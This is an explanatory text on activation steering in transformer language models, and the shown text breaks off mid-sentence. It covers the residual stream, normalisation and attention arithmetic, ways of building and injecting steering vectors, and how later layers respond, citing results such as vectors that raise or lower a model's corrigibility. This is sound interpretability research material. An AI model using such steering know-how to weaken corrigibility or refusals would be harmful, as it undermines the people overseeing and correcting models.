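# Activation steering in transformers and the evidence that its effects are causal

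## Hidden states and the forward pass of a transformer

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing the weights or the prompt. Researchers use it both to control models and as an experiment. If adding the vector changes the text, the vector caused the change, and this may also reveal something about how the model works in ordinary use. How much it reveals depends on what the network does with the vector afterwards, so this section first explains the ordinary computation.

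A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Almost all large language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their network had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation one token at a time. Most modern chat models keep only the decoder. The examples below use an 8-billion-parameter model built to the Llama 3 design, which has 32 layers, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and 4,096 numbers to represent each token at each layer (*Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, 2026).

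### The residual stream

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry, and gets a vector of 4,096 numbers for each position in the text. The 32 layers then revise these vectors in turn. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). If $X$ is the matrix of vectors entering a layer, one row per position, the layer computes

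$$Y = X + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(X))$$
$$Z = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(Y))$$

and passes $Z$ to the next layer. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, use the same two equations to work out which part of a layer carries the effect of a steering vector.

The attention and MLP blocks each compute an update from a normalised copy of the vector at a position and add it to that vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's embedding plus all the updates added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets one layer affect a later one by adding a vector that the later layer reads. The hidden state, $h$, is the value of the stream at one position after a given layer.

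Whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later block adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons remove what earlier layers added. There is reason to expect this, because far more neurons add to the stream than it has dimensions. By their count, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

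### Normalisation

Before each block, the model rescales a copy of the hidden state. Most recent open models do this with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of the older LayerNorm. It divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)} \odot g, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

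Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first, but Zhang and Sennrich found that dropping this step reduced quality little or not at all. For example, with all gains equal to 1, the two-dimensional state $(3, 4)$ has a root mean square of about 3.54 and gives an output of about $(0.85, 1.13)$. The state $(30, 40)$ gives the same output. Before the gains are applied, every normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a block receives the hidden state's direction but not its length.

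The position of the normalisation also affects the stream. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition, which rescales the stream at every step. Modern models normalise before each block ("pre-norm"), as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, so the stream remains a plain sum from the first layer to the last.

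Interpretability papers often leave normalisation out of their equations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual justification that, for a fixed input, normalisation amounts to a linear map and one scaling factor, and the neighbouring weights can absorb the linear map. But the scaling factor, $1/\mathrm{RMS}(h)$, depends on $h$, which steering changes. Leaving out normalisation therefore needs more care in steering studies than in studies that don't modify the model's activations.

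### Attention: where a head reads and what it writes

Attention blocks move information between positions. Until the first one runs, the vector for "is" contains no information about "France". Each block has several heads that work in parallel (32 in the 8-billion-parameter model), and its output is the sum of their outputs.

Let $u_i$ be the normalised hidden state at position $i$. Each head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = u_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = u_i W_K$ and a value $u_i W_V$. The query stands for what position $i$ is looking for, the key labels what a position has to offer, and the value is the content a head will copy if it reads from there. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and divides by the square root of the key's dimension to get a score $s_{ij}$. A mask removes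 later positions, so no token can draw on text that follows it. The head then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

The weights sum to one because the formula divides each exponential by their sum. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a head's weight on one position rises, its total weight on the others must fall. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights.

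Finally the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$, which returns the result to the full 4,096 dimensions:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, u_j W_V W_O$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head has two separable parts. The query and key matrices act only through their product $W_Q W_K^\top$, which they call the QK circuit and which determines which positions the head reads from. The value and output matrices act only through $W_V W_O$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes after reading from a position.

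In the weights of their small attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues found many errors caused by the split between the QK and OV circuits. For example, if one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", but the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", so it promotes "mind" and "bay" in both places.

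The split also suggests a way to study the parts of a head separately. One can run the model, record the attention weights, and then run it on a different input with those weights fixed. Any change in a head's output must then have come through its OV circuit. In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward blocks, fixing the attention weights makes the output a linear function of the input tokens. In deeper models the effects are harder to separate, because an early head's output can change where a later head attends, through its queries or keys, or what it copies, through its values.

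### Stored keys and values

The model first processes all the tokens in a prompt in one parallel pass called prefill. It then generates one token at a time, and each step uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The software stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. It doesn't store queries, because each step uses only the query at the newest position.

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the size of this store of keys and values. The 8-billion-parameter model saves memory by sharing one set of keys and values among each group of four query heads, which leaves 8 sets per layer, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. Over 32 layers, that makes 65,536 stored numbers per token.

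The cache matters to steering because little else connects one position to another. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes that attention is the only operation that mixes positions. A hidden state can therefore influence later positions only through the keys and values computed from it, or through the token the model generates, which becomes the next input. If somebody changes the hidden state after layer 16 at one position, layers 17 to 32 will compute and store different keys and values for that position, and later tokens will continue to attend to them. The entries from layers 1 to 16 at that position stay the same.

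### From the feed-forward block to the next token

The feed-forward block handles each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. It typically holds about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to Tarasov and colleagues. In Llama-style models it has a gated form,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(u) = \left[\sigma(u W_{\mathrm{gate}}) \odot u W_{\mathrm{up}}\right] W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function. The first two matrices expand the vector from 4,096 to 14,336 numbers, and the last one brings it back. Ferrando and colleagues pass on a helpful way to picture the simpler, ungated version. Each of the intermediate numbers, or neurons, responds to a particular pattern in the input, and when it is active it adds its own fixed vector to the stream. Because of the nonlinearity, doubling a change to the input need not double the change to the output. A small push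 may leave a neuron almost silent where a larger one switches it on.

After the last layer, Llama-style models apply one more RMSNorm and multiply the hidden state at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each of the 128,256 tokens, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{norm}(h) W_U)$$

Raising a single logit by 1 multiplies that token's probability relative to that of every other token by about 2.7. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. For example, it may append " Paris" to "The capital of France is".

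Because the final hidden state is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each feed-forward block. If the model applies a final normalisation, this holds only when the normalisation's scaling factor is fixed. Each term measures a component's direct contribution to the logits and leaves out its effect on the inputs of later components.

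### Properties as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a single vector should make a model more cheerful or more honest. It holds that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the hidden state $h$ lies along $v$. Barez and colleagues' version of the hypothesis predicts that the dot product should roughly track how strongly the property is present, and that adding a multiple of $v$ should shift the model's behaviour to match.

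The idea owes much to word embeddings. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so gender seemed to correspond to a constant offset between vectors. The pattern did not hold everywhere. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on early analogy tests but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

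Results in transformers are similarly mixed, and depend a lot on how the researcher defines the property. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small GPT model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. They fitted linear classifiers to its hidden states to identify the stone on each square. They first tried to classify stones as black or white, with 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they classified stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which showed that the hidden states did encode this information linearly.

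Models do not represent every property as a direction. Lee and colleagues cite work in which the days of the week lie on a circle, and other work in which the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. Another study found linear structure for relations that are common in the training data, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weaker claim, that models represent some properties as directions, is specific enough to be called a hypothesis. They argue that a linearity claim is testable only when it specifies the model, layer, property and dataset.

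One of the hypothesis's two predictions could be true without the other. Park and colleagues proved that, with a suitable definition of the inner product, the directions for measuring a concept and intervening on it can match. But their proof covers only the last hidden state before the unembedding, and steering for sentiment tends to work best in the middle layers.

Barez and colleagues call linearity a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they count the success of steering as part of the evidence for it. Lee and colleagues, however, list many papers that assume linearity in order to justify linear tools, including steering vectors. If a study assumes that the property it steers is a direction, its success at steering is weak evidence for that assumption.

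### Reading a hidden state and changing it

Suppose $v$ is a unit vector that separates French text from English text after layer 16, with French on the positive side. For an English prompt, a researcher computes $h \cdot v$ at the last position and gets −2, which correctly indicates English. Taking this reading doesn't change the model's computation, so every logit stays the same. The researcher then replaces $h$ with $h + 5v$, which raises the dot product to 3, and lets layers 17 to 32 run on the altered state. The next word may change from "the" to "le", or it may still be "the" if the later layers make little use of that direction. The reading of −2 is equally accurate in both cases.

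## Making a steering vector and adding it during generation

To make a steering vector like the French one in that example, a researcher computes it from the model's hidden states or trains it, then chooses a layer, a set of token positions and a strength for adding it. Two papers from 2023 set out the procedure that most later work follows, though later authors have changed nearly every setting.

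### A vector from one pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, needed only two short prompts and no training. Their method, Activation Addition, takes a prompt $p_+$ that expresses the wanted property (such as "Love"), a contrasting prompt $p_-$ ("Hate"), the user's prompt $p^*$, a layer $l$, a strength $\alpha$ and a starting position $a$. The steps are:

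1. Pad the shorter of $p_+$ and $p_-$ on the right with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on $p_+$ and save the hidden states that enter layer $l$, one row per token, as $H_+$.
3. Do the same with $p_-$ to get $H_-$.
4. Subtract row by row: $A = H_+ - H_-$.
5. Run the model on $p^*$ as far as the input of layer $l$.
6. Add $\alpha A$ to the hidden states there, with the first row of $A$ at position $a$, and let the remaining layers run.
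7. Generate text as usual.

$A$ is a short stack of vectors, one per token. In GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used in the first experiments, "Anger" and "Calm" are each two tokens, and the tokenizer puts the same end-of-text marker in front of both. The marker's hidden state is identical in the two runs, so its row of $A$ is zero. With $a$ at the start of the prompt, where Turner and colleagues kept it, this pair changes only two positions. The change affects the generated text through the keys and values computed from those positions.

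Adding the "Love" states without subtracting the "Hate" states had little effect on the completion of a prompt that began "I hate you because", while adding the difference made the completion affectionate. The subtraction probably helps because $H_+$ also contains whatever the model computes for any short prompt, and subtracting $H_-$ removes much of it.

Turner and colleagues' main example was a vector made from "weddings" and a blank prompt. When they added it at layer 6, the most effective layer, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also lowered the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) by about 12% on sentences from wedding-related documents and by under 1% on other sentences. A later revision of the paper added tests on larger models. With the love–hate vector, Llama 3 8B continued 67% of negative film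 reviews positively, up from 42% without it, but its text was somewhat less fluent.

The method was also fragile. A vector made from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" made GPT-2-XL write as if the tower were in Rome, but it didn't work in Llama 1 13B, where the anger vector also failed. Each published sample is the most striking of three attempts, so the counts above are better evidence.

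### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. (Many papers cite the work under the first author's other surname, Rimsky.) Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. "(A)" accepts and "(B)" refuses. The steering vector is the mean difference between the hidden states at the answer letter:

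$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D} \left[h_l(p, c_+) - h_l(p, c_-)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of examples, $p$ is the question, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the letters of the answers with and without the behaviour. Both prompts contain the same question, so its content largely cancels. The letters cancel only if the answer with the behaviour is "A" about as often as "B".

Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours from 290 to 1,000 pairs each, and added them at every position after the user's prompt. They tested each vector on 50 held-out questions. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer (the one that accepts correction by humans) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Steering hardly changed sycophancy, and adding the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60. The effect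 of steering varied as much between behaviours in free-form answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4's rating for corrigibility rose from 2.8 to 4.7 out of 10, while its rating for refusal stayed at 4.6.

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) retested both methods on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The benefit of adding more pairs levelled off at around 80 to 100 pairs. A vector from one pair lowered the 8B model's score on the knowledge test MMLU by 31%, whereas vectors from five or more pairs did not lower it. But even the averaged vectors made no obvious difference on 540 new questions that the team had written to resemble real use. This only partly conflicts with the results of Panickssery and colleagues, who made most of their free-form questions by removing the answer options from held-out multiple-choice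 items, so their vectors generalised to a new answer format more than to new subject matter.

The result also depends on which token's hidden state goes into the average. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the injection method fixed and varied only the source text and the position they read. For each source, they took the best success rate over a grid of layers and strengths. These rates averaged 48% for hidden states from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, compared with 20% for averages over answers that already display it. On tasks such as giving antonyms, states read just before the answer steered far better than an average over text that included it. They conclude that useful vectors come from moments when the model is about to produce the behaviour.

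Contrastive Activation Addition largely follows this rule, even though it uses the state after the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 usually goes on to justify whichever letter it has been made to give, so the letter comes just before most of the behaviour.

Ye and colleagues also improved on the ordinary contrast by subtracting a baseline from each state. The baseline was the state for the same final question and answer opening, but without the instruction or examples that induce the behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, this raised the success rate of mean vectors from 60% to 86%.

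An indexing error can spoil a steering vector. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that the fixed token positions used for extraction often held padding or an end-of-sequence token. The paper fixed this by locating the answer's closing parenthesis separately for each model.

### Training the vector

Instead of computing $v$ from examples, one can learn it by gradient descent. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the vector changes. Given prompts $x$ and responses $y$ that show the wanted property, the usual objective is

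$$\min_v \; -\sum_i \log p\left(y_i \mid x, y_{<i};\; h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha v\right)$$

Training feeds the model each fixed response, scores its prediction of every next token, and adjusts $v$ to make the response more probable. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, added a contrast to this objective. RePS, their method, trains $v$ so that adding it makes the response with the concept more probable than an ordinary response, while removing the hidden state's component along $v$ makes the ordinary response more probable. They also drew a random strength at each training step, which made training more stable.

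Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained the strength together with the direction, so that nobody has to search for a good $\alpha$ afterwards. One training step changes the product $\alpha v$ by

$$(\Delta\alpha)v + \alpha(\Delta v) + (\Delta\alpha)(\Delta v)$$

They require all three terms to keep a useful size as the model's width $n$ grows, so the learning rates for $\alpha$ and $v$ should scale as reciprocals of each other. They start the entries of $v$ at around $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\alpha$ at a tuned constant times $\sqrt{n}$. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the entries of $v$ start at about 1/64 and $\alpha$ starts at 64 times the constant.

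In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) recorded how a prompt instruction such as "be sycophantic" changed the hidden states of a response, then trained a steering intervention to reproduce those changes. The instruction changed some tokens' states a lot and others hardly at all, and adding the same $\alpha v$ to every token cannot reproduce that variation. Their intervention therefore computes a separate strength for each token from its hidden state.

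Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break hidden states into tens of thousands of features, each with its own direction. The researcher picks a feature that seems to match the concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, found that simple baselines beat this approach. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this finding and reports that sparse autoencoders can perform better.

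The benchmark's judge, a language model, rates each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that fails on any one of them scores zero. These are results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.191 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, improved selection | 0.546 |
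| Difference in means | 0.322 |
| Trained vector, objective above | 0.788 |
| Trained vector, RePS (Wu and colleagues) | 0.892 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens only (Bao and colleagues) | 0.905 |
| Prompting | 1.075 |
| Token-specific strengths at all layers (Heyman and Vandeputte) | 1.120 |

Training clearly helps here, but many of these concepts are topics, such as terms related to apple trees, and the ranking may differ for traits like honesty. Training also needs example responses and a search over settings, both of which *COLD-Steer* (2026) aims to avoid. Difference in means needs only forward passes, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) still describes it as a common approach.

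### Adding the vector during generation

A hook is a function that the software calls whenever a chosen layer finishes, and that can replace the layer's output. The following pseudocode adds $\alpha v$ after layer $l$ at every decoding step:

```
v     = v / length(v)              # keep only the direction
alpha = r * typical_norm           # typical_norm: mean length of h after layer l

function hook(h):                  # h: [batch, positions, d], output of layer l
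    if phase == "prefill" and not steer_prompt:
        return h                   # leave the prompt unchanged
    return h + alpha * v           # same vector at each position in this call

attach hook to the output of layer l
phase = "prefill"
state = model.run(prompt)          # computes and stores the prompt's keys and values
phase = "decode"
repeat:
    token = choose(state.logits)
    stop if token ends the text
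    state = model.run(token, state.cache)    # one new position per call
remove hook
```

Each decoding step processes a new position, and the hook changes that position's hidden state once, so the additions do not accumulate in one state. The model predicts the first generated token from the last position of the prompt, so this token comes from an unsteered state if `steer_prompt` is off. Without a cache, the model recomputes the whole text at each step, and the hook needs a list of the positions to change. Layer numbering also commonly causes mistakes. Activation Addition changes the input of layer $l$, which is the output of layer $l-1$.

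A run with $\alpha = 0$ adds no steering vector, so it checks the rest of the set-up. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes such a run. Its method is otherwise typical of recent work and adds a unit-length mean difference at layer 40 at every position. The model always picks the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain differences between outputs. The run with $\alpha = 0$ reveals any difference between this copy of the model and the one that produced the original responses.

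### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually try several layers on held-out examples and keep the best, which tends to be in the early middle of the network. Panickssery and colleagues found layer 13 best in the 7B model and usually 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Hao and colleagues found layer 15 best in Llama 3 8B and layer 29 best in Llama 3 70B. Very early layers may not yet have computed the property, and if the vector is added late, few layers remain to act on it. When Panickssery and colleagues moved their layer-13 vectors to other layers, the effect dropped steeply at around layer 17.

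The norm of hidden states generally grows with depth, so the same $\alpha v$ is a smaller relative change in a later layer. Panickssery and colleagues used one multiplier for all layers and acknowledge that this could have skewed their choice of layer. A fairer sweep would try several strengths at each layer.

### Choosing the positions

Activation Addition changes a few prompt positions, while Contrastive Activation Addition changes every position after the prompt. Both options remain in use. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes modes for steering all tokens or only the response. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes adding a vector only at the last prompt token, not during generation.

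Steering at every position influences the model steadily but also disturbs every step of its computation. Bao and colleagues measured this disruption on a short version of the arithmetic test GSM8K, where unsteered Gemma 2 9B answered 93% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 9% with a trained vector added at every position, and to 68% with one trained for only the first two and last two prompt tokens. The four-token vector expressed its concept less well in these prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, though in the larger Qwen2.5 32B it did better than steering everywhere. Bao and colleagues warn that a vector trained for every position does not simply transfer to a few positions, because the two kinds of vector work differently and have different best directions.

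Some methods choose which token positions to steer based on their content. *VERS* (2026) steers a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks in its thinking, and in the smallest model it starts at the 256th generated token. Other methods measure how far each hidden state already lies along $v$ and steer only those where this value is too low.

### Choosing the strength

A bare value of $\alpha$ means little, since its effect depends on the lengths of both $v$ and $h$. *Steering Awareness* (2025), for example, keeps the raw length of each mean difference, so the same $\alpha$ gives different pushes for different concepts. A more comparable measure is the relative strength

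$$r = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, adding it turns the hidden state by an angle whose tangent is the relative strength $r$. The angle is about 6 degrees when $r$ is 0.1, 45 degrees when $r$ is 1, and 84 degrees when $r$ is 10. Normalisation removes most information about the hidden state's length, so the addition affects the next block mainly through this change in direction.

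Published strengths vary widely on this scale. *VERS* scales the added vector to the length of each hidden state, $h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert N$ with $N$ of length 1, and uses $\alpha = 1$ in its smallest model. Turner and colleagues estimated that their anger vector, at its working strength of 10, was nearly ten times as long as the states it changed. They added it at only two positions, which may be why the text stayed readable. Hao and colleagues, who report raw multipliers, found that the desired answers became more common as the multiplier rose to about 2 in Llama 3 8B and 6 in the 70B model. Beyond that the effect reversed, and past 10 the models wrote gibberish. The sign can also need testing, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* uses held-out questions to choose the sign, layer and strength.

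### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt also changes the hidden states, but through tokens that pass through every layer, and the model's attention determines how much each later token changes. Steering requires access to the hidden states, which most commercial interfaces don't provide, but it lets the user vary the strength continuously. Fine-tuning changes the weights. It takes more compute but can teach a new skill, which Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can do. Prompting is often the most effective of these at producing a behaviour, as the table suggests, but a user can tell the model to ignore a prompt. When Wu and colleagues had users tell Gemma 3 12B to ignore its system prompt, instructions to avoid a behaviour scored at most 0.43 out of 2, while a trained vector that suppressed it scored 0.87. Prompting and steering also combine well. For formatting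 instructions in the small model Phi-3 mini, Heyman and Vandeputte measured 73% compliance with a prompt alone, 63% with single-layer steering alone and 90% with both.

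## What later layers do with the added vector

Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha v$ to every hidden state after layer 16 of a 32-layer model. Each operation in layers 17 to 32 acts on the vector differently. The examples below use a two-dimensional hidden state $h = (3, 4)$, with $v = (1, -1)$, $\alpha = 2$ and all normalisation gains equal to 1.

### The skip connection

Because the residual stream is a running sum, $\alpha v$ stays in it to the end of the network unless a later block cancels it. Let $F_k(h_k)$ be everything that layer $k$ adds when the steered state $h_k$ enters it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, collect these updates into one term and write the final state as

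$$h_{\text{final}} = h + \alpha v + R(\alpha), \qquad R(\alpha) = \sum_{k} F_k(h_k)$$

where the sum runs over the layers after the injection. Without steering, the final state is $h + R(0)$. Steering therefore changes it by $\alpha v + [R(\alpha) - R(0)]$. The $\alpha v$ part is identical for every prompt and every steered token, while the bracket is the later layers' response and depends on the text. A vector added after the last layer gets no such response and can act only on the logits directly.

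To measure how uniform the total change is across tokens, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one at a time, by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. At every later layer, they compared each token's shift with the average shift. One layer after the injection, the cosine similarity was always at least 0.8. For vectors added in the first few layers, it fell to about 0.3 late in the network before rising again at the last layer. At 0.3, most of the shift is specific to the token, so it comes from the later layers' response rather than from $\alpha v$ itself.

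The later layers also do not convert a vector added at an earlier layer into the vectors that training finds at those layers. The shift produced by the layer-14 vector had a similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one trained at layer 20.

### Normalisation

Applied to the steered state, RMSNorm gives

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h + \alpha v) = \frac{h \odot g}{\mathrm{RMS}(h + \alpha v)} + \frac{\alpha\,(v \odot g)}{\mathrm{RMS}(h + \alpha v)}$$

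The original state and the steering vector share a denominator, so a strong vector shrinks everything else that the block reads. In the example, the steered state is $(5, 2)$, with a root mean square of about 3.81. The normalised state moves from about $(0.85, 1.13)$ to $(1.31, 0.53)$, of which $(0.79, 1.05)$ comes from $h$ and $(0.53, -0.53)$ from $v$. The contribution of $h$ is 7% smaller than before, although nobody subtracted anything from it. Larger strengths shrink it much further:

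| $\alpha$ | $h + \alpha v$ | After RMSNorm | Contribution of $h$, relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (4, 3) | (1.13, 0.85) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (1.31, 0.53) | 0.93 |
| 4 | (7, 0) | (1.41, 0.00) | 0.71 |
| 10 | (13, −6) | (1.28, −0.59) | 0.35 |
| 100 | (103, −96) | (1.03, −0.96) | 0.04 |

As $\alpha$ grows, the output approaches $(1, -1)$, the normalised steering vector, regardless of $h$. Raising $\alpha$ from 100 to 200 barely changes the output. The first coordinate rises to 1.41 and then falls back towards 1, so even a linear component that takes it as input would respond most at an intermediate $\alpha$.

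Adding the same vector also has less effect on a longer state. Adding $2v$ to $(30, 40)$, which points the same way as $(3, 4)$, moves the normalised state only to $(0.91, 1.08)$.

This saturation extends to the whole network. Each later block reads a normalised input, so its output stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes, and $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded too. Since $\alpha v$ has no such bound, it eventually dominates the final state. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to prove that, with every position steered, the logits tend to

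$$\mathrm{norm}(v)\,W_U \quad \text{as } \alpha \to +\infty, \qquad \mathrm{norm}(-v)\,W_U \quad \text{as } \alpha \to -\infty$$

The output does not depend on the prompt in either limit. In experiments on eleven language models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the behaviour this predicts. At a raw strength of 200, the ten most probable next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The models' average error in predicting ordinary web text rose with steering strength and then levelled off, as it should once the output stops depending on the input.

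The logit lens gives the same limit, $\mathrm{norm}(v)W_U$, by normalizing $v$ and multiplying it by the output matrix without running the model. A researcher who steers at extreme strength therefore learns nothing about the later layers beyond what the logit lens already shows.

Saturation sets in at different steering strengths in different parts of the network. The input to the block just after the injection is $h + \alpha v$, while the input to the final normalisation is $h + R(\alpha) + \alpha v$. Hidden states grow with depth, so $h + R(\alpha)$ is usually much longer than $h$, and the vector can dominate the next block's input while being a minor part of the final state. Unsteered positions have no $\alpha v$ term and receive the vector's influence only through attention, in a bounded amount.

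The normalisation gains $g$ depend on the model and differ between layers, so each block receives $v \odot g$, which points in a slightly different direction each time. In models with the older LayerNorm, subtracting the mean also removes any part of $v$ that is equal in all coordinates.

Normalisation can also block a vector. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues' vectors for layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21% average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, compared with 36% for layer 22 and 38% for layer 25. When they trained further vectors after each component between layers 24 and 25, performance largely recovered once they added the vector after layer 25's input normalisation. The normalisation may have limited the vector through small gains or a large denominator, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

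Some methods avoid shrinking $h$. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the hidden state within a chosen plane instead of adding a vector to it, which keeps the state's length constant. The next normalisation then divides by the same number as it would without steering, and components outside that plane reach the block unchanged.

### Where attention heads read

Leave out normalisation and position encoding for a moment, and let $M = W_Q W_K^\top$ be the QK circuit of one head. With $v$ added at every position, the score between a reading position $i$ and a source position $j$, before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, becomes

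$$(h_i + \alpha v)M(h_j + \alpha v)^\top = h_i M h_j^\top + \alpha\, v M h_j^\top + \alpha\, h_i M v^\top + \alpha^2\, v M v^\top$$

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, give the same four-term expansion. The terms $\alpha h_i M v^\top$ and $\alpha^2 v M v^\top$ contain the key computed from $v$. Neither depends on $j$, so they add the same number to every score that position $i$ compares, and softmax cancels it. What remains is $\alpha v M h_j^\top$, the match between the query computed from $v$ and the original key at $j$. The new attention weights are

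$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\, e^{\alpha v M h_j^\top/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{l \le i} a_{il}\, e^{\alpha v M h_l^\top/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

Steering adds the same vector, computed from $v$, to every query. This multiplies each old attention weight by a factor that depends on the content at $j$ but not on the querying position, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose a head has scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the added vector matches only the last position and raises its score by 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42.

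The query side is easiest to study alone when the researcher adds a vector $r$ directly to a head's queries. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, show that, at strength $\lambda$, the score of position $j$ relative to another position $j'$ then changes by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; r \cdot (k_j - k_{j'})$$

The effect of $r$ on a head's attention depends only on the differences between keys. If $r$ is perpendicular to all of these differences, the head's attention does not change, and neither does anything else, because this kind of steering acts only through attention. Experiments by Luo and colleagues fit the formula. When they removed from $r$ the directions in which keys vary most, its effect on a truthfulness test largely disappeared, even when those directions accounted for only 20% of the keys' variance.

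A vector added to the residual stream also changes keys, values and feed-forward inputs, so it can work without changing the attention weights. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal steering lost only about 9% of its effect when they froze all attention weights.

The cancellation on the key side is exact only under the simplifications above. With RMSNorm, the vector contributes

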